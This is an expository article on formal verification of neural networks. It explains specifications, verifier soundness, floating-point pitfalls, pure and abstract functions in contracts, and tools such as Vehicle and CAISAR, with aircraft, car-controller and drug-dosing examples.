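# Trained models as pure, abstract functions in formal specifications: what is assumed and what a proof then means

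## Writing a trained model into a specification

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses proof, and not only testing, to establish that a system does what people require of it. A formal specification states those requirements in a language with an exact meaning. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small factorial routine always stops and produces the factorial of its input. The specification was easy to write because mathematicians had already defined the factorial.

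Trained models are harder to specify. A trained model is a neural network whose numerical settings come from an automatic process run on example data, so no programmer wrote the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) recounts Turing's proof and then asks what it could mean to prove that a network recognises cats. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat picture, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who had one would probably not need the network.

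So people specify narrower properties. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network takes five measurements, such as distance and speed, and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "no turn needed" must stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. This requirement is exact, but much weaker than requiring the aircraft to avoid collisions.

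Most specifications of networks have the form *if the input lies in D, the output lies in S*, where D is a set of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. Robustness, the property that researchers have studied most, has this form. For a photograph that the network labels correctly, D is the set of all images whose pixels differ from the photograph's by at most some small amount, and S is the set of all outputs that give the same label.

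### A network as a chain of layers

The simplest kind of network is a chain of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed simple function, the activation, to each result. The most common activation, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training chooses the entries of A and b for each layer. After training they stay fixed, so the whole chain is a single function f : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers.

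Bollig gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of three units, and one output y. The hidden weights are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the output weights are (1, 1, −1), and all the added constants are zero. Written out:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
h₂ = max(x₂, 0)
h₃ = max(−x₂, 0)
y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For the input (3, 5), the hidden units are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (2, −1), they are 3, 0 and 1, and the output is 2. The network always returns the larger of its two inputs. The difference h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂, and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise.

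Here is a property of this network in the standard form. D is the set of inputs where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. S is the set of outputs between 0 and 1.

### How a verifier reaches its verdict

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model or program meets a specification. It searches for a counterexample, an input in D whose output falls outside S. It treats the network's arithmetic as a system of equations, adds the condition that the output is outside S, and looks for a solution. If there is none, the property holds. Running the network on a million inputs from D would not prove this, since D contains infinitely many. VNN-LIB, the language in which most verifiers accept their problems, follows the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition reads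 each specification as the description of a counterexample, so "no solution" means the property holds.

To search for a counterexample in the small network, suppose some input in D gives y > 1. Since x₂ is not negative, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0, so only h₁ has two cases to check. If x₁ is larger than x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. Otherwise, h₁ = 0 and y = x₂, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1, and neither allows a negative y, so no counterexample exists. If the output had to be at most 0.9 instead, the input (0.95, 0.2) would be a counterexample, since it gives y = 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95.

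Real networks have thousands of ReLU units or more, and each one whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute. On D, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1 and h₃ is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y is at most 1, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could be large at once. To tighten it, verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one again. The strongest current tools combine this splitting with tighter bounds. In the 2026 competition the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

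A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions. A verifier that stopped at the loose bound above, "y is at most 2", would be sound but incomplete, because it would fail to prove something true. Safety depends on soundness rather than completeness, because an unsound verifier can report a false property as proved, whereas an incomplete one only leaves its users without an answer.

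A verifier whose method is sound on paper can still have bugs in its code. The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including 955 for an unfinished prototype, 94 for the tool that came fourth, and one for the winner. A false report of a violation is easy to catch, because the organisers can run the network on the supposed counterexample, which they do in one fixed version of a standard runtime. A false report of a proof comes with no counterexample to run, so some benchmark problems have answers that their makers know in advance, and a few verifiers now produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

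### Numbers in a machine

The reasoning above used exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation in base two with a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits and the 64-bit format keeps 53. This leaves gaps between the numbers a format can represent, and the gaps grow with the size of the number. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. Just above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, they are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent odd whole numbers there. After each operation the machine rounds the result to a number that the format contains, normally the nearest.

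Szász and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which the format cannot represent. That value lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216, so subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. The 64-bit format can represent 16,777,217 exactly, so the answer is 1.

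The order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, because the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. The order doesn't affect a sum of real numbers, so programmers let software use whichever order runs fastest, and a layer that adds thousands of products can add them in many orders.

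The small network computes this same sum when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2^24. The larger input is 1, so f returns 1. A 32-bit program computes h₁ as 1 + 2^24, rounds it to 2^24, computes h₃ as 2^24, and returns 0. The property "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ lies between −2^24 and 0, the output is at least 1" is true of f, and a sound verifier that reasons about real numbers may prove it, but the 32-bit program violates it at this input.

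### From a proof to a system

People want to use verification to learn about a running system, such as an aircraft or a service that answers requests. The argument from a proof to a conclusion about that system has three premises.

1. f has the property: whenever the input lies in D, the output of f lies in S.
2. The deployed model computes f. The deployed model is the program that actually runs, with its number format, software, hardware and order of operations.
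3. The vectors stand for the things that the specification is about.

Therefore the system behaves as specified.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. A verifier, though, supplies only premise 1, and the other two need support from somewhere else.

Premise 3, that the vectors stand for the right things, concerns the embedding, which turns things in the world into the numbers a model receives. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) verifies a controller that keeps a car on a road in a crosswind. The car's sensor reports a position between −4 and 4 metres, and the embedding adds 4 and divides by 8, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If the car's software divided by 10 instead, the theorem about the network would still be true, but the car might leave the road. Other embeddings leave some values in the input range without a meaning. *Neural Network Verification is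 a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input that means "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1. Verifiers usually receive the whole range from 0 to 1, because checking the cases separately takes too much computation, and may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither.

Premise 2, that the deployed model computes f, looks like a single claim and contains at least four.

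The specification assumes that the model file being verified matches the model being run. A verifier reads a stored file of architecture and weights, often in the exchange format ONNX, while the team that trained the network may run its own original code or a compressed copy. Cordeiro and colleagues write that conversion into ONNX is still largely manual and unverified, and that most publications extend the guarantee from the converted network to the original without saying so. Sometimes the verification work creates the difference. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first version of VNN-LIB could handle only one network at a time, so users merged several networks into one file before verifying, and the merged file was not what they ran.

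Applying the proof to a program also assumes that the program uses the same arithmetic. The 32-bit program that returned 0 above had the right file and weights, but its arithmetic was different. Researchers have used such mismatches to violate properties proved for larger networks in real arithmetic. A mismatch is not always harmful. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the 32-bit version of the small network also stays between 0 and 1, because the rounding errors are too small to carry a result past 1. Showing this took a separate argument about rounding that the proof about f did not contain. A proof can also address machine arithmetic from the start. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof-checking system Lean, can interpret the same model either in bit-level 32-bit arithmetic or in real numbers with rounding after each operation.

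Writing a trained model as a function f assumes that the same input x always gives the same output vector f(x). When a graphics processor splits a sum among many units, the order of the additions can change from run to run, and the result can change with it. Szász and colleagues therefore write the deployed model as r(x; θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is the environment in which it runs. If the environment varies, they let r(x; θ, E) be the set of all outputs that could occur and require the property to hold for each of them. Repeatability alone does not guarantee that a program computes f, since a program could return 0 for the input (1, −2^24) on every run even though f has a different value there.

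Finally, it assumes that the output depends only on the input. The function f has one argument, with no place for the time of day, earlier requests, a random seed, or other users' requests that a server processes in the same batch. If any of these can change what the deployed model returns, a theorem about every x in D doesn't cover every case, because x alone no longer determines the output. A mathematical function meets this condition by definition, but programmers have to ensure it in code, where an operation that meets it is called a pure function.

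## What a pure function is, and why proofs need one

A pure function is an operation that always returns, gives the same output for the same input, and changes nothing else. Programmers use "function" more loosely, for almost any named piece of code that returns a value, and plenty of that code meets only two of these three conditions.

### Three demands

Suppose an operation looks for the square root of a whole number x by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an n with n × n = x. For 9 it returns 3, but for 10 it runs forever. It never gives two answers for the same input, and it neither reads nor changes anything else, so it isn't a pure function only because it doesn't always return. An operation that stops with an error message has the same problem, since it produces no output either.

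An operation that adds x to the seconds on the computer's clock always returns and changes nothing. But a call with x = 5 may return 17 now and 18 a second later.

An operation that returns x² and also adds 1 to a counter always returns 25 when given 5. It is still impure because it changes the counter, and other code may read the counter and behave differently after each call.

Determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output, is therefore only part of purity. The square-root search and the counting operation are both deterministic, but neither is pure.

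Whether an operation is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. The clock operation is an ordinary function if its inputs are x and the time. *Practical Reasoning About Invocations and Implementations of Pure Methods* (Darvas and Leino, 2007) applies this idea to code that reads a program's memory. The verifier it describes works on Spec#, an extension of the programming language C# with contracts, and represents each such operation by a mathematical function that takes the whole memory as an extra argument. An operation that looks up a bank balance is then still a function even if it returns a different number after a deposit, because the deposit changed the memory. A model can be treated as a function in the same way if all its extra inputs are listed, which might include a random seed or the other requests in its batch.

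Purity is also different from being easy to understand. A network with a billion weights is pure if its program always does the same arithmetic in the same order, even if nobody can explain any of its outputs. Rolling a die is easy to understand but not pure. Because a pure function has one value for each input, a proof can use f(x) as the name of that value, whether or not anyone can explain it.

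### Why specifications admit only pure operations

A specification often has to mention an operation by name. Darvas and Leino give the example of a bank's bonus rule, which increases an account's balance by 2 per cent if an operation called IsPremium classes the account as premium. Because the rule mentions only the operation's name, the bank can change its definition of a premium account without changing the rule. People who specify a system that contains a network want to refer to the network's function, f, by name in the same way.

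Some tools turn specifications into checks that run along with the program, so a side effect in a specification can change what the program does. Suppose a ticket machine's specification requires nextTicket() to be below 100, and each call to nextTicket issues a ticket. Every check then uses up a ticket, so the machine hands out different numbers depending on whether the checks are on. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) describes three policies on this problem. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, banned functions from specifications altogether. JML, the Java Modeling Language, allowed functions that its tools could prove pure. Eiffel programmers were asked to avoid functions with side effects, but the language did not enforce this.

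Barnett and colleagues wanted a looser rule than JML's. Their main example is an operation that computes a slow result for x, stores it in a private table, and looks it up the next time x is requested. They call this operation observationally pure because code elsewhere in the program can't detect the change to the table. An operation passes their test if deleting a check that calls it makes no difference that outside code could observe. The example would fail if the programmer also published an operation that returns the number of entries in the table, because outside code could then detect each call with a new x. Time, memory and power consumption don't count as observable here, although all three may matter to the person paying for a model.

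Proofs also need purity because in ordinary logic f(x) has a value for every x of the right type, so an operation that never returns cannot be treated as a function. AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2013) gives the example of a function isValid(x) that returns the opposite of isValid(x). When run, it calls itself forever. If a verifier accepts it as a definition, isValid(x) is true exactly when it is false, and the verifier can then prove anything. At the time, the tools for JML, Spec# and AdaCore's own language SPARK did not check that such functions terminate, but SPARK's verifier let a faulty definition affect only the proofs of code that used it, directly or indirectly.

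According to OpenJML's *Pure methods*, JML currently requires an operation used in a specification to terminate, throw no errors, leave the program's existing state unchanged, and not depend on random events or the system clock. The JML keyword "pure" guarantees less, because it allows an operation to create a new object and return it. Specifications need the stricter "spec_pure", which forbids that.

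Darvas and Leino give an example of why it matters whether an operation creates new objects. Suppose an operation M creates an object and returns it. The == operator normally checks whether two objects are the same object, so M() == M() is false when the program runs. But a verifier translates both sides into the same mathematical term, and every term equals itself, so it proves M() == M() true.

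Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Lean both separate pure functions from code with side effects. Dafny's *What is the difference between function, method, function method* explains that only methods may have side effects and only functions may appear in expressions. In Lean, an operation that reads a file or calls a server has a distinct type, so a theorem can't use its result as if it were a plain number. The networks in *TorchLean* don't need that type. Each one is a finite graph of operations without cycles, so working through the operations in order always ends and gives one result.

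### From two outputs to a contradiction

A pure function's outputs must be repeatable because logic requires that f(x) = f(y) whenever x = y. Leino and Middelkoop (2009) call this functional consistency in *Proving Consistency of Pure Methods and Model Fields*. The rule comes with the notation f(x), so it applies whether or not anyone writes it into the specification.

The contract gives the verifier a link between this notation and the running program. For an operation M, Darvas and Leino add the clause "result = #M(x, memory)" to the contract, where #M is the mathematical function that stands for M. If a program stores M's answer, the verifier can use this clause to prove that a later mention of M in a specification refers to the same answer. They justify the clause by the standard requirement that pure operations be deterministic.

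Suppose a model has the contract result = f(x) but is not deterministic, and two calls on the same x return 0.49 and 0.51.

1. By the contract for the first call, f(x) = 0.49.
2. By the contract for the second call, f(x) = 0.51.
3. Both statements are about the same value, so 0.49 = 0.51.
4. Subtracting 0.49 from each side and multiplying by 50 gives 0 = 1.
5. Let P be any statement at all. Since 0 = 1, the statement "0 = 1 or P" is true. Arithmetic also proves that 0 is not 1, so P must be true.

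P could be "the aircraft never collides". It could equally be "the aircraft always collides", and the same five steps prove both.

A verifier normally finishes before the program runs, so it doesn't have the outputs 0.49 and 0.51. A program might call the model twice on x, store the results as a and b, and open a valve if they differ. The contracts give a = f(x) and b = f(x), so a = b, which contradicts the condition for opening the valve. The verifier concludes that the line that opens the valve never runs, and it will accept any claim about what happens there, including that the pressure stays safe. When the program does run, a is 0.49 and b is 0.51, so the valve opens even though every step of the proof was valid, because the proof relied on a false contract.

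A contract can also be contradictory even if the function is never called. AdaCore's example is a function that returns a pseudo-random whole number that is at least 0 and less than Max, where Max may be any whole number from 0 up. When Max is 0, no such number exists. Other contradictions arise only when two contracts are combined. Leino and Middelkoop give the example of a function n with the contract n(i) = p(i) and a function p with the contract p(i) = n(i) + 1. Each contract is consistent on its own, but together they imply n(i) = n(i) + 1.

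In *Reasoning About Method Calls in Interface Specifications*, Darvas and Müller (2006) proposed that a verifier should rely on a contract only if, for every permitted input, some output meets it. They also wanted it to reject functions whose contracts refer to one another in a circle, and to accept a function that refers to itself only if the chain of references must end. Automatic provers were bad at finding the required output, even in easy cases, so Leino and Middelkoop's tool guesses candidates from the text of the contract. For a function that returns the larger of x and y, it tries 1, x and y, and asks the prover to show that, for every input, at least one of them meets the contract.

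These safeguards would not have caught the model that returned 0.49 and then 0.51 for the same input. If its contract only requires a number between 0 and 1, many functions satisfy it, such as the one that always returns 0.49. The specification is therefore consistent, but the model isn't any of the functions it describes. Checking the contract can't reveal this, because the fault is in how the program runs.

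### Choice operators

Someone who knows that a model's outputs vary might try to build the variation into f by letting f(x) be *some* number that meets the contract, rather than a definite value. Logic has had an operator for this since David Hilbert's work on the foundations of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epsilon Calculus* (2002) defines εx A as a term that denotes some x that satisfies A, if there is one. TLA+, a language that describes a system by the sequences of states it may pass through, has the same operator, called CHOOSE.

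The CHOOSE operator in TLA+ picks a fixed but unknown value. Lamport (2002) remarks in *Specifying Systems* that mathematics has no nondeterministic functions, though people with more experience in programming than in mathematics often take CHOOSE to be nondeterministic. He compares two specifications. In the first, x equals "CHOOSE a natural number" at the start and after every step, which allows only one behaviour, where x is the same unspecified number forever. In the second, x only has to be a natural number at every step, so it may be 3, then 17, then 3 again. Only the second resembles a model whose outputs vary.

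Mistaking CHOOSE for a nondeterministic choice is easy to do, and it can make a check pass for the wrong reason. A user of TLC, a tool that explores the states of a TLA+ system, noticed that "CHOOSE 2 or 3" almost always gave 2, and wanted TLC to explore both cases. In *About CHOOSE construct*, Merz (2018) answered that CHOOSE has to be deterministic, because otherwise an expression might not equal itself, and suggested writing "there is a v among 2 and 3 such that the next state uses v" instead. A later user wanted to check that a variable never became 2, whatever function updated it, but selected the function with CHOOSE. In *A CHOOSE+TLC conundrum* (2023), Merz explained that TLC uses a single function, which may well be the one that always returns 1, and the property then holds. The property can fail if the function may differ at each step.

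A proof about CHOOSE, unlike a run of TLC, has to cover every value the operator might have picked, but it still assumes that the value does not change. Replacing "f is a function" with "f(x) is some number between 0 and 1" does not change the five steps above for the model that returned 0.49 and 0.51.

Dafny has both kinds of choice, and *Compiling Hilbert's ε operator* (Leino, 2015) explains how they differ. A statement that sets x to some value meeting a condition may pick a different value each time it runs. An expression that makes such a choice must be deterministic, since Dafny guarantees that a call to a function equals itself. Determinism is hard to achieve in running code. Suppose Pick(S) returns some element of the set S, and a program calls Pick(A + B) and Pick(B + A), where + means union. The two unions are the same set, so the verifier proves that the calls agree. It will even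 accept a division by zero in a branch that runs only if they disagree. But if the running program stores sets as lists and Pick returns the first item, the two lists may begin with different items, and the calls may then disagree.

"The same input" means whatever the specification treats as equal, even if the machine stores it in two different ways. Leino considers having the program remember every value it has picked and reuse it where possible, but then the list would grow and the program would slow down. Whenever a choice expression has to run, Dafny instead requires a proof that only one answer is possible. For a set of whole numbers, the programmer can meet this requirement by asking for the smallest member.

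A server could also make a model behave as a function by storing the first output for each input and returning it on every later call. This would work only as long as the store survived, and which function callers got would depend on chance.

### Function, relation or distribution

There are three common ways to write a model into a specification. After two calls on the same x, with results a and b, they give a proof different facts:

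- Function: a = f(x) and b = f(x).
- Relation: C(x, a) and C(x, b), where C(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for x.
- Function to probability distributions: a and b are both random draws from the distribution P(x).

Under the relation, each call may return any output that meets the contract, and a places no constraint on b. Szász and colleagues use such a relation for deployed networks, the set of all outputs that could occur when the computing environment varies.

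Suppose a shop uses a model to score refund requests, with a contract that the score lies between 0 and 1. One part of the program calls the model and pays the refund if the score is above 0.5. Another part calls the model again on the same request and sends a rejection letter if the score is 0.5 or lower. The shop wants a proof that no customer gets both a refund and a rejection letter.

If the model is a function, the proof takes one line. For both events to occur, f(x) > 0.5 and f(x) ≤ 0.5 would both have to hold, which is impossible. The argument doesn't use the contract, and it works for a network of any size, trained well or badly.

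If the model is a relation, the claim is false. The contract permits a score of 0.51 on the first call and 0.49 on the second, and the customer gets both. Properties of a single call can still be proved, such as that a score is never 1.2. The shop can make the claim true again by calling the model once and using the stored score in both places. The proof then needs only the fact that one number can't be both above 0.5 and at most 0.5.

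If the score is drawn from a distribution, we can ask how often the customer gets both. Let p be the probability that the score for this request is above 0.5. If the two draws are independent, which is an extra assumption, the customer gets both with probability p(1 − p), which is 25 per cent when p is 0.5 and about 1 per cent when p is 0.99.

If f meets the contract for every x, the relation allows everything f can do, so any property that holds for all behaviours of the relation also holds for f. The same is true of a program that samples its outputs, as long as every output it could draw meets the contract. A proof that relies on f(x) = f(x) doesn't carry over from the function to the relation. The relation is therefore the safer choice for anyone unsure whether a model always gives the same output for the same input, but choosing it means giving up theorems like the one proved in one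 line above. Leino passes on similar advice from people who turn formal specifications into running code. They recommend describing an undetermined result by a relation, because it is hard to get from an underspecified function to a program.

Distributions suit language models that sample their replies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define a small programming language for AI agents in which each reply is a draw from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far. Their Lean program that runs the agents is still an ordinary function, because it takes the random outcomes from an extra argument, called an oracle, and always does the same thing for a given oracle. This makes randomness an input, much as memory was for Darvas and Leino. They also pass the program a limited supply of "fuel", a standard way to ensure that a recursive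 function stops. They prove that drawing an oracle at random and running the program gives the same distribution of results as their mathematical definition of the language. The rule that equal inputs give equal outputs still holds, but it now applies to the distribution P(x), and two draws from it may differ.

*Verification of Equivalent-Results Methods* (Leino and Müller, 2008) describes an approach between the function and the relation. It deals with operations whose results may differ from call to call but are always equivalent, in a sense that the programmer defines. For the refund model, two scores could count as equivalent if they fall on the same side of 0.5. The shop can then prove its original property again by assuming only that all calls on one request give equivalent scores. A model that returns 0.71 and then 0.73 satisfies this assumption, but one that returns 0.49 and then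 0.51 does not. Equivalence cannot be defined as differing by at most 0.02, because that is not an equivalence relation. The scores 0.49 and 0.51 are that close, and so are 0.51 and 0.53, but 0.49 and 0.53 are 0.04 apart.

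## A model declared by its type and contract alone

The proof that no customer gets both a refund and a rejection letter used only one fact about the model, that it is a function, so the shop could have written the proof before anyone trained the model. Many specifications treat models this way throughout. They give the model a name, a type such as ℝ² → ℝ, and a contract, and leave out its layers and weights. The name then stands for an abstract function, and a proof may use only its type and stated properties. Logicians call such a function symbol uninterpreted.

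A pure operation need not be abstract, because purity concerns what the operation does when it runs and abstractness concerns what a proof about it may use. The small network that returns the larger of its two inputs is pure, but the earlier proof used its weights, so it did not treat the network as abstract. Suppose instead that a specification declares only m : ℝ² → ℝ and the contract "if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output". This is enough to prove that m(0.3, 0.9) is at most 1, but not that m(0.3, 0.9) = 0.9 or that m(a, b) = m(b, a) for all a and b. Both equations are true of the network but false of the function that always returns its first input, which also meets the contract.

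Hiding the weights does not make a model pure. If a server returns 0.49 and then 0.51 for the same input, an abstract f leads to the same contradiction as a function written out in full. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool whose specification language, WhyML, treats models as pure, abstract functions on vectors. The paper explains "pure" as free of side effects, which is only one of the three conditions for purity. Writing nn @@ x assumes the other two, since it stands for the one output of nn on x.

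### One theorem for many models

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split a safety argument into two claims. Let N be the trained network, ψ its contract, and Φ(f) the statement that the whole system is safe when f is used as its model.

- ψ(N)
- for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(f)

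A neural network verifier proves the first claim. People prove the second in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Together, the two claims imply Φ(N).

Because the second claim doesn't mention N, it still holds if the team retrains the network on new data and gets N′. Only ψ(N′) needs a new proof, which may fail because training can easily break a property that the old weights had. The team can keep its argument about the rest of the system, which is usually the part that took people weeks. The claim also covers functions that are not networks, such as a lookup table or a hand-written rule.

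Finding ψ means working backwards from Φ. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They began with the requirement that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceed a safe limit, and asked which property of an arbitrary dosing function would guarantee it, before turning to a network.

### Declaring a network in Vehicle

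Vehicle, the language behind the car controller mentioned earlier, is built around such declarations. The contract for m looks like this:

```
@network
m : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x .
  0 <= x ! 0 <= 1 and 0 <= x ! 1 <= 1 => 0 <= m x ! 0 <= 1
```

"Tensor Real [2]" is a list of two real numbers, and "x ! 0" is the first entry of x. The specification doesn't include the weights or the number of layers. The user supplies the model file when running the compiler, which checks that the file's inputs and outputs fit the declared type. Vehicle also lets the user supply numbers this way. In the dosing specification, the rates at which a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug are parameters, so the same specification can be used for different patients.

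The compiler turns the specification into a training loss, a set of verifier queries, and a file for a proof assistant.

The training loss measures how badly a network violates the property. Vehicle offers several translations from logic to numbers. In one, DL2, the condition y ≤ 1 becomes max(y − 1, 0), so an output of 1.3 gives a loss of 0.3 and an output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0. Minimizing this loss tends to reduce violations but does not guarantee that the network satisfies the contract, so the verifier still has to check the result.

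The compiler writes a separate verifier query for each way to violate the property. The "bounded" property needs two queries, one for an output below 0 and one for an output above 1.

The translation is harder when the specification mentions quantities other than the network's inputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the example of checking whether there are positive numbers a₀ and a₁ with f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0. The query language has variables only for the inputs x₀ and x₁ and the output y. The compiler therefore solves x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ for a₀ and a₁, which gives a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. It then generates a query to check whether x₀ + x₁ > 0, x₀ − x₁ > 0 and y > 0 can all hold.

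Some contracts cannot be translated for a verifier. Vehicle rejects a property that mixes "for every" with "there is", such as "for every concentration there is a temperature at which the model gives a dose", because verifiers only search for a single solution.

### What Agda accepts without proof

The proof assistant Agda receives a file in which the network is a postulate, a name with a type but no definition, which Agda accepts as given. The file also states the contract as a theorem, with a call back to Vehicle in place of a proof. Vehicle looks up the recorded verdict of the verifier, Marabou, and a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the hash still matches, Vehicle reports that the property holds, and Agda accepts the theorem.

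The record avoids rerunning Marabou every time Agda rechecks a file. Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2022 that Marabou needed about 20 seconds for the car controller, while Agda may recheck a file several times a minute as someone edits it. The hash also detects retraining, because a changed model file makes the Agda proof fail until someone verifies the new model.

Agda's own logic has checked nothing about the network at this point. Trusting the finished theorem also means trusting several other things.

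One assumption is that Marabou's verdict is correct, and experiments by Alberti and colleagues give some reason for caution. They checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, each once in the rescaled units that the networks use and once in ordinary units. Marabou's Python interface returned counterexamples to three properties in ordinary units that should have had none. It also returned a counterexample to a property in rescaled units that Marabou had proved through another interface. Alberti and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic caused this last error. All of the errors were false counterexamples, not false proofs.

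Another assumption is that the compiler's translations mean the same as the original specification. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the training loss and the verifier queries agree with the specification, but they did not prove this for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof for one step of the export, which decides whether each true-or-false expression should become a computation or a logical statement. That proof assumes that Vehicle's type-checker code is correct.

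The same paper's appendix prints the files that Vehicle generated for the car controller in four proof assistants. The Agda and Imandra files have the correct embedding, (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, which is x + 0.5. This turns a reading of 3.25 into 3.75, which is far outside the range that Marabou checked. Because the file states the contract as an axiom, Rocq would accept it with either embedding.

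A third assumption is that nobody has edited the generated file. Daggitt and colleagues admitted in 2022 that a careless or malicious user could change the theorem's statement in the Agda file without Vehicle detecting it.

The other proof assistants differ in where the contract is assumed. In Rocq and Imandra, it is an axiom that any later proof may use. Isabelle instead uses a "locale", a named block that fixes a function and assumes the contract only inside the block. A theorem proved there has the form "for every controller that meets the contract, …", so it adds no axiom to Isabelle. But Daggitt and colleagues have connected only the Agda and Rocq exports to the record with the hash, so users of Isabelle and Imandra have to remember to verify a retrained model.

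### Writing the network out in full

A proof can avoid most of this trust if the proof assistant contains the network itself. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) does this in Isabelle. Its import command reads a model trained with the TensorFlow library and turns the weights into real numbers inside Isabelle. The paper's example of the file format has three parameters: two weights of about −4.73 and −4.61 and an added constant of about 2.27. Isabelle then has the network's complete formula, so a user can try to prove any true statement about it.

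*TorchLean* takes this approach in Lean but still uses outside verifiers. A verifier must produce a certificate, a record of the bounds it computed, which Lean checks against the network's graph of operations. A bug in the verifier then causes the check to fail rather than produce a false theorem.

The obstacle is the network's size. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights, while specialised verifiers handled networks of up to millions of neurons. Earlier projects in Coq, as Rocq was then called, used networks of 10 or 20 neurons. The car controller had over 20,000, though this was far more than the task needed, according to the paper describing it. The dosing network has five inputs, layers of 128 and 64 units and one output, for a total of 9,089 parameters. That is not much beyond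 what proof assistants have handled alone, so the car controller is better evidence that abstraction helps with scale.

In the CAISAR platform, a WhyML specification obtains a model with the operation read_model, which takes a file name, and applies it with @@. WhyML defines neither operation, so the model is abstract in the specification. Before proving anything, however, CAISAR replaces both with the contents of the file and passes the result to existing verifiers, so it can handle models of any size that those verifiers can handle. Each result therefore concerns only the file named in the specification. Vehicle's approach also gives a theorem about every f that meets the contract, which still holds if the file changes.

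Even a language for verifier queries can be defined without fixing what a network is. Roy and colleagues formalised the query language VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda over an abstract theory of networks. One way to instantiate that theory is to interpret a network as a function on real numbers.

### Contracts that are too weak or impossible

A theorem about every f that meets the contract is only as informative as the contract. Vancomycin damages the kidneys in high concentrations, and the dosing contract guards against that. With the parameter values in the file generated for Rocq, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D, and the limit is 30. If c is the concentration when the model chooses the dose, the contract comes to this:

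D ≥ 0 and c + 0.0415 × D ≤ 30

The function that always returns 0 meets this contract, since it prevents overdose by never giving any antibiotic. Sirman and colleagues note that too little vancomycin risks treatment failure, but the contract does not prevent underdosing. For a patient with no drug in the blood, the contract also allows any dose up to about 720, whether the patient's temperature is 36.5 °C or 40 °C.

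The theorem is still true and useful. The designers meant the contract to provide safety and the training data to provide good doses, and ordinary tests can measure how good the doses are. But the theorem would also hold for a controller that does nothing, so "formally verified" on its own is little evidence that the controller treats anyone. A quick test of how much a contract requires is whether a constant function can satisfy it. No constant function satisfies the car controller's contract, because it requires a strongly negative output for some pairs of readings and a strongly positive one for others.

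Strengthening a weak contract can make it impossible to meet. Suppose a hospital adds the rule that any patient with a temperature above 39 °C must get a dose of at least 100. If such a patient's concentration is already 29, the original contract allows a dose of at most (30 − 29)/0.0415, or about 24. No dose satisfies both limits, so no function meets the new contract.

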